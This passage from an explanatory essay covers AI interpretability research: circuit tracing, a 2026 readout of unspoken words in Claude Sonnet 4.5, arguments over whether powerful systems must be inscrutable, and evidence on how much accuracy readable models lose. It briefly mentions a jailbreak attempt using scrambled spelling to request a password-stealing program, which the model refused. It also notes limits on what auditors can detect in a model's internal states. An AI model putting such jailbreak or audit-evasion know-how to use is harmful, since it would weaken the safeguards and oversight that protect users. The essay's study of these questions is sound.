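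The failures show more clearly what is missing. One prompt asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The model correctly answered "B", but the graph showed little more than that the answer came from a feature active after the correct option. The method does not explain why the network draws on some earlier words rather than others, which was the interesting part in this case. Another prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for a password-stealing program, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error that the imitation could not account for, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

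Small networks built for one task are easier to understand. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it used. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. It used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. The researchers could reuse a part they understood, as programmers do, even though they had trained it rather than written it.

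Training can also make a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones, typically while its internal complexity falls. In such cases there may be a compact method for researchers to find. But the same paper judges that the field has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework or key concepts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's announcement of its 2025 results, says that its researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

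### Unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different way to read a model's internal states. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words that the model might produce. At each layer the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. A small change in h changes the state at the final layer, and the researchers computed the slopes of that effect for the current and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 texts. If J is the table of average slopes and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final state into scores for tokens, the readout is

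softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in ordinary text generation. The result is a ranking of the words that the state would, on average, tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging matters because the slopes for a single text would mix this general tendency with whatever that text happened to require.

The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the readout showed the same word. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" in its internal state with the one for "Rugby", it wrote "Rugby". In another test the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither appeared in the text.

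Only about 25 such words were meaningfully active at a time, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal states, but they had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers split the internal pattern for a concept into the part that these word directions could express, typically 6 to 7 per cent of its variation, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to swap one concept for another. Swapping the word part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5 per cent. So the share of a model's activity that a method captures can be a poor guide to how much the method explains.

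Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. The paper likens this to the difference between a plan that someone can describe and the unnoticed adjustments that keep her upright. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work from outside the company in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but after several rounds of discussion with one of its researchers, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. They reviewed the experiments but did not independently repeat them.

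Gurnee and colleagues call the method approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Even where it works well, it can miss information the model is using, so an auditor who doesn't find a concept in the readout cannot conclude that the model isn't using it. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readout while it was reading. When it was asked what the next word would be, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout.

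## Does power require systems too complex to understand?

Researchers can partly explain how a language model adds two numbers, but not how it does most other things. Perhaps they just need more time. Or perhaps nobody could follow any system that does so much, whoever built it and however they did so. The argument for the second view has three premises:

1. The world needs a long description, because it contains a vast number of facts that do not follow from a few general laws.
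2. A system that copes with the world must contain much of that description.
3. Nobody can grasp anything so long.

If these claims are true, any other method would produce systems just as hard to understand by the time it became as powerful as deep learning, so deep learning itself is not the cause of the loss of comprehensibility.

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, argues that a powerful AI system will be hard to understand whether its knowledge is written by hand or learned. If programmers write into the code that tyres are usually black, they must also write that some tyres are not black, that muddy ones stop looking black, and so on for everything else in the world. The code then becomes too long for anyone to follow. Otherwise they must write a learning algorithm that finds such facts itself. That algorithm may be short and clear, but so was the one that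 produced GPT-3, and GPT-3 is still hard to understand.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* attributes the difficulty of understanding today's networks to the breadth of human writing. It also argues that these networks are easier to study than any other known way to build a general intelligence. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of one connection between them can take a huge amount of work, whereas a trainer can read any weight in a network exactly. But nobody can check yet whether a very different system would be just as hard to understand, because no one has built one that predicts text equally well.

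### What happened to hand-built systems

From the 1970s, programmers built expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used a few hundred rules to recommend antibiotics, and in one evaluation specialists rated its choices about as highly as those of medical experts. But a doctor had to type in answers to questions about the patient, so a person had already turned observations of the patient into symbols the program could use.

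Readable rules also became hard to manage in large numbers. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. In 1987 Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years. About half changed every year, and engineers were finding the changes increasingly hard to make.

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia states them. Over four decades, his staff collected tens of millions of statements. Cyc found some commercial uses but never became the general reasoner Lenat had hoped for.

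In computer vision, researchers spent decades designing ways to find edges and distinctive patches in a picture. In 2012 a trained network won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The older programs were not readable either, because they applied large numbers of trained weights to the features that people had designed.

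In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern throughout the history of AI. He says that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes it. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, for example, methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that people should build only the methods for discovering them.

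He names two methods that keep improving with more computing power, search and learning, and they differ in how hard they make a program to understand. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by search. It worked through its possible moves, the replies to each and so on to a certain depth, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that left it best off against the opponent's best play. Anyone can understand this procedure in a minute, even though nobody can foresee the moves. So a chess program became stronger than any person while its method stayed easy to understand. No such short procedure was available for speech and vision, where programs relied mostly on trained weights.

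Sutton does not see language models as a triumph for his lesson. He has since argued that they are on the wrong path because they learn by imitating people, which he says babies and animals do not do. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, replies that imitation saves an enormous amount of computing, since a system that learned everything from scratch would have to repeat much of what evolution and culture have already done. Whether a system learns by imitation or from scratch, programmers do not write its knowledge by hand.

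This record is good evidence that people cannot type in enough knowledge about the world, but weaker evidence that a readable system could not hold that much. Anyone who knew Cyc's notation could read its entries one by one, and its staff had far less computing power and data than the people who train modern networks. Language models can now write code and formal statements much faster than Cyc's staff could, but nobody knows how powerful a readable system built with them could become.

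### A sequence that defeats any predictor

A mathematical result seems to give the argument stronger support. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, studies programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. These predictors have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it.

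For every predictor p, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. To build it, find out what p predicts before it has seen anything, and make the first bit the opposite. Then show p that bit, make the second bit the opposite of its next prediction, and carry on in the same way:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ).

One simple predictor repeats the last bit, and predicts 0 for the first bit. Suppose each bit of the sequence is chosen to be the opposite of the prediction. The first bit is then 1. The predictor next predicts 1, so the second bit is 0. It then predicts 0, so the third bit is 1. The sequence is 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

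That sequence is easy to continue, so the programmer might add a second rule, "predict the opposite of the last bit". The program follows whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far, and repeats the last bit if they are tied. It can now learn both 1111… and 101010…. But the same method produces 1001100110011…, and the improved predictor gets every bit wrong.

The defeating sequence is never much more complex than the predictor. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A program can generate the defeating sequence by containing a copy of the predictor and a few instructions to run it, flip the answer and repeat. If those instructions take c bits, then

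K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c.

Now suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It cannot learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n. It follows that

K(predictor) > n − c.

So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must be about a million bits long. Making the predictor choose at random doesn't help, because the recipe can estimate how likely the predictor is to choose each bit and use the less likely one. The predictor then does no better than chance.

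Legg also shows that mathematicians cannot prove how powerful such predictors are. The argument uses a program that searches through every possible proof in some formal system. When it finds a proof that a particular predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, it prints that predictor and stops. The search program is short because it contains only the system's rules, some instructions and the number n, which takes only about 30 bits to write down even if n is a million. If it found such a proof, this short program would generate a predictor that no program much shorter than n bits can generate. So if the system proves only true statements, the search must fail whenever n is large enough. Predictors with this power exist, but nobody can prove within the system that any given program is one of them.

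Legg estimates that for reasonable choices the limit is around 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 typed characters. He concludes that beyond some point, people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. People do build neural networks largely by experiment, but the theorem rules out only proofs that a program can learn everything up to a certain complexity. Someone could still prove that the same program always answers within a second, or never deletes a file.

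### Hard sequences and real ones

The theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and few of the sequences that make this difficult are likely to matter in practice. Legg proves that one small, fixed predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It discards programs whose output doesn't match those bits, then uses the first remaining program in a fixed order to predict the next bit.

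Only sequences slower to compute than this can require a complex predictor. A machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years to do the 2¹⁰⁰ steps for the hundredth bit. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute.

The small predictor is just as impractical, because after 100 bits it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next prediction. A useful system has to answer quickly and learn from limited data, so it can't test every possible explanation and needs much of its knowledge in advance. This is a good reason to believe the second premise, but it doesn't come from Legg's theorem, which assumes unlimited time and data. Legg says that the problem becomes much harder to analyse with realistic limits on both.

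A system can also keep some of its knowledge outside its program. Legg gives the example of a long random string followed by 0s forever. The sequence can be arbitrarily complex, but a predictor that always outputs 0 learns it without storing the random string. If the predictor did need the string later, it could look back at the record. Similarly, a language model that can consult an encyclopedia doesn't need to hold every capital city in its weights, and people can check those facts in the encyclopedia too. The weights must still hold enough knowledge for the model to find the right entry and interpret it.

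### Long but legible

The third premise is false as it stands, because people can understand something very long if they can take it one part at a time. A telephone directory with a million entries is far too long to remember, but nobody finds it mysterious. One sentence explains how to read any entry, and changing one person's number doesn't affect anyone else's. By contrast, a list of twenty switches fits on a page, but if the switches all affect one another, understanding them may mean considering more than a million combinations of settings.

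Someone could even build a language model as a directory that lists, for every pair of words, how often each third word came next in a large collection of text. Anyone could look up why it predicted "tea" after "cup of". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible entries. But two words are too little context for writing an essay, and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible runs of ten words, almost none of which anyone has ever written. A good model therefore has to find regularities that also apply to sentences nobody has written, rather than just list cases. Wolfram (2023) describes learning as compressing data by using its regularities.

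Compression can make things harder to read. Compressing the directory into a smaller file makes it impossible to find a number by looking at it. Superposition seems to have a similar effect in neural networks, which is why Anthropic's researchers spread Haiku's concepts over many more units before labelling them. So a network is hard to read partly because its contents are tightly packed, and not only because it contains so much.

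Other regularities make a description both shorter and clearer. The school method of addition replaces an endless table of sums with a few lines. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* compares today's researchers with an astronomer in 1600 who despaired of Tycho Brahe's vast tables of planetary positions, shortly before Kepler used them to discover his laws. But Kepler succeeded because planets move in nearly perfect ellipses, and nobody has found a similarly simple pattern in everything that people write about.

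Some defenders of the argument doubt that a simpler system with the same power exists, and compare TeX with Microsoft Word. TeX, a program for typesetting books and papers, has tens of thousands of lines of code, while Word and the software around it have many millions. The computer scientist Alan Kay blames bad engineering for the size of such software. The defenders reply that TeX is short because its users have to learn its strict rules. Word lets people put a table, a picture or a spreadsheet almost anywhere, so its programmers had to allow for a huge number of combinations. Users of a language model can ask for anything, so on this view the model has to be bigger still.

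The comparison explains well why flexible software is long. But Word also shows that long software can be understandable enough to work on. Its programmers reuse the same basic components throughout, and someone who repairs the spelling checker needs to know little about how the program draws charts. TeX suggests that a system can also be kept small by asking more of the user. Similarly, a bank can use a much simpler program to process a form with ten boxes than to process whatever its customers choose to write.

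A system that can do a great many things will probably be long, and people will be able to understand it only piece by piece. But nobody has shown that a powerful system can't consist of pieces that people can understand, so the argument doesn't establish that power requires systems too complex to understand. Training isn't designed to produce such pieces, however, and so far researchers have found them in only a small part of what any large network does.

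### Restricting how people build

Byrnes was responding to a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky complained about inscrutable matrices. The tweet was part of a discussion of how to secure models against users who trick them into breaking their rules. People who share this complaint can accept that the world is complicated. Some of them argue that engineers who want something both complex and secure restrict how they build it from the start, because it is much harder to build it by any method that works and secure it afterwards.

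Suppose a programming language allows a loop only if the program fixes the number of rounds before the loop begins. Every program in this language must finish, because each loop repeats something that finishes a fixed number of times. We know this without reading the program. A programmer can't write "apply the Collatz rule until the number reaches 1", but she can write "apply it 1,000 times and report whether the number reached 1", which in practice may be just as useful.

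Trainers can restrict networks in a similar way. Suppose the owner of a spam filter wants a guarantee that adding the word "free" will never lower a message's spam score. The trainer can forbid negative weights on every path from the count of that word to the score. If the units only add up their weighted inputs and replace negative sums with zero, a higher count can never lower any unit's output, so the score can't fall. This is true for any number of layers, so people can be certain of this property without inspecting the weights or understanding the rest of the network.

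The guarantee limits what the filter can learn. If the user belongs to a free-software group, the word might be a sign of wanted mail, but the restricted filter can't learn this. The method also works only for properties that someone can state exactly, such as "the score never falls". A rule like "never help a burglar" is hard to write as mathematics.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that science could overcome every difficulty he lists in making powerful AI safe if it had a century and unlimited attempts. He believes that simple, robust solutions exist but that people won't find them in time. His example is the function that each unit of a network applies to its weighted sum. Most researchers once used S-shaped functions such as the spam filter's 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of that function is never more than 1/4, so ten layers of it can shrink the slopes used in training to less than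 a millionth of their size. A simpler function, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, avoids this for any unit with a positive sum, but it took decades to catch on.

If Yudkowsky is right, today's networks are unreadable because of the order in which people happened to make discoveries, and a more readable kind of AI may still be undiscovered. His example shows that researchers can miss a simple improvement for a long time, but it doesn't support the idea that a more readable kind exists, because this improvement made deep networks easier to train without making them easier to read.

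Others would let the system's knowledge of the world stay unreadable as long as people can read its goals. Such a system would choose the action with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

where a trained network supplies the probabilities P, and people write down U, which is how good each outcome is. AlphaZero comes close to this. Its developers wrote the rules of chess and the definition of a win in ordinary code, and training set the weights that estimate which positions lead to a win. Nobody can read those weights, but anyone can read what counts as winning.

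This works for chess because checkmate has an exact definition. If a hospital's system had the goal "patients recover", it would need a way to judge from scans and records whether a patient had recovered. If a trained network made that judgment, people could read the goal but not how the network decided whether it had been met. Language models also don't store their goals separately from their knowledge, so researchers would first have to find out whether the two can be separated.

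### Wolfram's trade-off

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, thinks the obstacle lies in the nature of computation. Some calculations have a shortcut. For example, you can add up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives 500,500, instead of adding them one at a time. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so the only way to find the result is to go through the steps.

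In his 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Wolfram inferred that there is "an ultimate tradeoff between capability and trainability". Learning relies on regularities, and computationally irreducible processes have too few. A network therefore can't learn to predict the results of such a process, although it can use an ordinary program to run one. He concluded that writing essays must be "computationally shallower" than people had assumed, since networks learned to do it. This should encourage anyone who hopes to understand the networks. Wolfram suggested that it also brings us closer to a theory of how people use language.

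Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), is more pessimistic. He argues that a system must be reducible for people to predict what it will do, and that a reducible system can't use the full power of computation. In his view, training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right results, much as a builder makes a wall from whatever stones are lying around. People can trace every step of such a process, but he doesn't expect them to find a general explanation of why it works. The two essays are compatible if training can use small irreducible pieces but can't fit large ones together, which is roughly what Wolfram suggests.

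Wolfram's evidence comes from systems far smaller than a language model. One is a grid of black and white cells, which a computer fills in row by row. The colour of each cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above, according to one of two rules, and training decides which rule applies at each place. In one test, the pattern had to start from a single black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. The computer repeatedly switched the rule at a random place and kept each change that did not make the result worse. It found grids that met the goal, but most were messy, and Wolfram could see no clear mechanism in them.

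Yet this task has a simple solution. Under one of the rules, a lone black cell produces only one black cell, directly below it, while under the other rule the cell directly below turns white. So the builder can use the first rule everywhere except directly below the black cell in the row where the pattern should end. Wolfram points out that placing the second rule just once is enough, and that random changes normally don't find this solution.

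The simple grid does this job exactly as well as the messy ones, so their complexity adds nothing to their power and comes from the way the computer searched. In a similar task with different rules, Wolfram had the computer try every single change and make the best one each time. Starting from a uniform grid, it reached the goal slowly but in an orderly, mechanical way. On a harder task, where the grid had to compute a mathematical function, this method soon got stuck, whereas random changes worked. This is some evidence that insisting on order can make solutions harder to find, but it does not show that no orderly solution exists.

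Wolfram also doesn't prove that the messy grids are irreducible. He says only that we can expect them to be. A process can look messy and still have a short explanation that nobody has noticed. Quirke and colleagues found that a small network trained to add numbers contained an algorithm that researchers could work out.

Guarantees would be possible even if a computation were truly irreducible. A program could search for the factors of a large number by a process that nobody can predict, multiply together whatever it finds, and print the factors only if the product equals the original number. Any factors it printed would be correct, even though no one could say in advance whether it would find them. Wolfram may still be right about tasks such as recognising faces, for which decades of work by hand produced nothing as simple as one well-placed rule. But his experiments can't show that power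 requires systems too complex to understand, because in his clearest example the simple solution works just as well.

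## How much accuracy do understandable models lose?

Wolfram's simplest grid worked as well as the messy ones. Many people expect that practical systems are different, and that a model loses some accuracy with every step towards being readable. The best-known chart of this belief comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plotted the main methods of machine learning by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning had the highest accuracy and the lowest explainability. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, had the lowest accuracy and the highest explainability, and the other methods lay in between.

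### A chart with no data behind it

Gunning labelled the chart "notional". It did not come from an experiment, and neither axis had units. DARPA did not yet have a way to measure explainability. It planned to test whether explanations helped people with their tasks, and the programme's evaluator was to start in 2017 by working out how. Gunning and Aha again called the chart notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), and wrote only that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. DARPA used the chart to show that it wanted to fund methods that people could understand better and that still performed well.

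Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that researchers have treated such sketches as fact. She asks which algorithms could have produced the curve, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a network from 2018 would be unfair. She adds that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a good model until it gets worse. Doing so would not show how accurate the best readable model could be.

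### Predictions from tables

Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, but she is writing about high-stakes decisions, such as bail, loans and medical treatment, and mainly about tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact such as age or blood pressure. On such data, she says, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complicated methods and much simpler ones. This is plausible because people have already done much of the hard work by deciding which facts to record. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which takes the same position, notes that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements.

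Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading its models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. After several rounds of corrections, its most accurate models were short ones with meaningful inputs. Benchmarks that test every method on the same fixed data don't measure this benefit.

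### Three rules and a secret score

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely someone is to reoffend. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program that finds short lists of rules for the same purpose. One of its lists predicts whether a person will face a new charge within two years:

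1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict yes.
3. If the person has more than three earlier offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The program looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misjudged + 0.005 × number of rules,

not counting the final "otherwise". An extra rule therefore has to remove at least half a percentage point of error to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the program rules out whole families at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, and the first three rules of another list already misjudge 34 per cent of people. Any list that begins with those three rules must score at least 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355, so the program can skip all of them. With several shortcuts of this kind, the search took about a minute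 on average and ended with a proof that no other list of the permitted rules did better on the training data. When the researchers turned off one of the shortcuts, the program ran out of memory after more than two hours without finishing.

The researchers used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, and tested each list on people whose records the program had not used. Lists like the one above were right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions. They also tried eight other methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found no significant differences.

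These results are weaker evidence about deep learning than they seem. None of the eight methods was a neural network, and all of them used the same 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, which gave a complicated method little to exploit. COMPAS is not especially complicated either, according to Rudin. Experts designed it by hand, and it is a black box because the company keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that people could follow it if it were published. The comparison does show that the secrecy and the long questionnaire brought no measurable gain in accuracy.

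Neither method was very accurate. About 46 per cent of the people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54 per cent of the time. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly, a form with 130 answers has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent for a form with three answers.

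Rudin reports that in a 2018 credit-scoring contest, too, readable models predicted loan defaults as well as black boxes did. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but one team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize for it.

### Why a simple model often exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a general explanation for such results. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four people give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models f in some family F whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best:

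error(f) ≤ error(best) + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of a family of models whose error rates are within a chosen margin of the best model's. Suppose a family has five models, whose predictions are wrong for 33, 33, 34, 34 and 41 people out of 100. With a margin of one percentage point, the first four are close enough to the best, so the ratio is 0.8. If one of those four is a short list of rules, using it adds at most one mistake per 100 people compared with the best model.

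Real families are too large to search like this, but the ratio can still suggest whether a simple model is worth looking for. Suppose a family has 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of the family, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5 per cent. If only 10 of the 100,000 are good, that chance rises to about 0.9999⁵²⁶, or 95 per cent.

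Semenova and colleagues admit that the random scattering is artificial, because simple models resemble one another and may all be bad for some tasks. But they also prove that a large set must contain a simple model under more natural conditions, roughly when every complicated model has a simple one close to it. They advise running several standard methods first. If very different methods do about equally well, the set is probably large, and it makes sense to spend time looking for a readable model.

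Noise helps to explain why the set is so often large for data about people. Suppose a complicated model is wrong about 5 per cent of cases and a simple one about 10 per cent. Now let chance reverse 30 per cent of the outcomes, as when somebody unexpectedly finds a job and stays out of trouble. The complicated model's error becomes

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.32,

and the simple model's becomes 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.34. The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to two.

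*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds that noise makes a complicated model more likely to fit accidents in its training data and then do badly on new cases. When analysts check for this problem, they switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share perform well. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best decision trees became shallower. This reasoning fits crime and illness, where much depends on events that nobody has recorded. It gives little reason to expect that a simple model will work for recognising dogs in photographs, because people nearly always agree on the right answer.

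### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s a team in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to identify low-risk pneumonia patients, whom doctors could treat at home. The science magazine Nautilus reported that neural networks were right more often than any other method. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

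Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma indicated low risk. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real, because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they seldom developed severe complications. The network was trained on the same records and had presumably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could find it among the weights and remove it. The team judged the network too risky and chose logistic regression instead.

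Testing on more of the hospital's records would not have exposed the danger. Suppose 10 per cent of ordinary patients die, compared with 5 per cent of asthmatic patients in intensive care and 20 per cent of asthmatic patients without it. A model that rates asthmatic patients as the safest group would match all the hospital's records, including any the team keeps back for testing. It becomes wrong when doctors follow it and send those patients home. Removing the asthma rule would make the model safer but lower its measured accuracy.

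In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate score for each fact and for some pairs of facts:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

Training sets the shape of each function, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. On records of about 14,000 patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time doctors could see the error and correct it. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but it suggests that improved readable methods can recover much of the accuracy that older readable methods lost.

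Understandable models may still lose some accuracy. Nautilus also describes an insurance company for which IBM built a neural network and a less accurate set of rules. Every percentage point mattered to the company, but it chose the rules because its staff could relate to them. The article does not report how much less accurate the rules were.

### Networks trained on many tables

Most of this evidence is older than the newest neural networks for tabular data. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described one called TabPFN in *Nature*. They trained it on millions of artificial tables, and it can fill in missing answers in a new table without further changes to its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

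At default settings, TabPFN had an average score of 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. The scale gives 1 to the best method on each table and 0 to the worst, so a large gap in score can reflect a small gap in AUC. If the best method on a table had an AUC of 0.92 and the worst 0.87, a gap of 0.187 in score would be less than 0.01 in AUC. In November 2025 the developers of a successor, TabPFN-2.5, reported that it beat XGBoost, another tree-based method, on every small or medium-sized classification table they tried, with both at default settings, but a count of wins doesn't show how large the margins were.

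These comparisons did not include short rule lists, so they don't measure how much accuracy a court or a hospital would lose by choosing one. They do show that complicated methods for data in tables are still improving, so a result from 2018 may not hold against a network from 2025.

### Photographs, speech and language

Readable models do much worse when the input is a photograph. A table's age column means the same thing in every row, but a pixel near the corner may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so a rule about that pixel is useless. Rudin agrees that a short list of important pixels makes no sense. When Yann LeCun and colleagues compared ways of reading handwritten digits in 1998, simple weighted sums of the pixels got 12 per cent wrong, while a deep network got about 1 per cent wrong. The weighted sums were not easy to read either, because they contained 7,850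 adjustable numbers.

Rudin hopes to make networks for images partly readable. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a bird's head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the layers that compute how similar two throats are remain an ordinary deep network, so a birdwatcher can see which throat the network matched and judge whether the match is sensible, but can't follow how the network made it.

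For speech and general text, no readable model is nearly as accurate as a deep learning model. The directory of word pairs described earlier can't write an essay, and the systems that can do so have billions of weights.

Reading a person's intended arm movements from brain activity poses a similar choice. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, discuss a simple formula from 1986 and a neural network from 2012. Scientists find the formula easy to follow and useful despite its false assumptions, while the network predicts more accurately but is hard to understand. Crook and Kästner grant that there may be a real trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding for any single model. But they argue that a hard-to-read model can still serve neuroscientists' goal of understanding the brain if they study the model afterwards. Rudin likewise accepts black boxes as tools for exploring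 data, for example to find out how accurate a readable model should aim to be. In both cases people can use a network's power without making the network the final product.

### Where the exchange is real

Understandable models therefore do lose accuracy on photographs, speech and language, where a system has to discover for itself which features of the input matter. They often lose little, and sometimes nothing, when people have already recorded the important facts in a table and the outcome depends heavily on chance. For large tables with little noise, the loss could be anywhere in between, and someone has to measure it for each task.

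Small losses in accuracy are hard to measure. Each test of the rule lists used only about 700 people, so chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. A test of that size could easily miss a one-point improvement, which would avoid 10,000 mistakes over a million decisions. Whether avoiding those mistakes matters more than being able to read the model depends on who suffers from them and whether reading the model would prevent other mistakes.

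Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She also considers a stronger rule that would forbid the black box if a readable model did equally well. Either rule would put the burden of proof on the seller, as the normative presumption does. The reporting rule would also produce the figures that the DARPA chart lacked.

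### Readable models can still mislead

Like COMPAS, the rule lists from Florida were more likely to wrongly predict a new charge for black people and to miss one for white people. The lists do not mention race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the black people in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. A short list isn't necessarily fair, but it makes it easier to find such a cause and to argue about whether the rules are fair.

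People can also mistake a prediction for a cause. The third rule does not imply that erasing someone's record would make them less likely to offend. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists only predict, and that nobody should base policy on them as if they showed causes.

People who understand how a model works may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a simple formula with all its weights, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with few inputs were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who could see the weights were worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment.

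## What the comparison with living things shows

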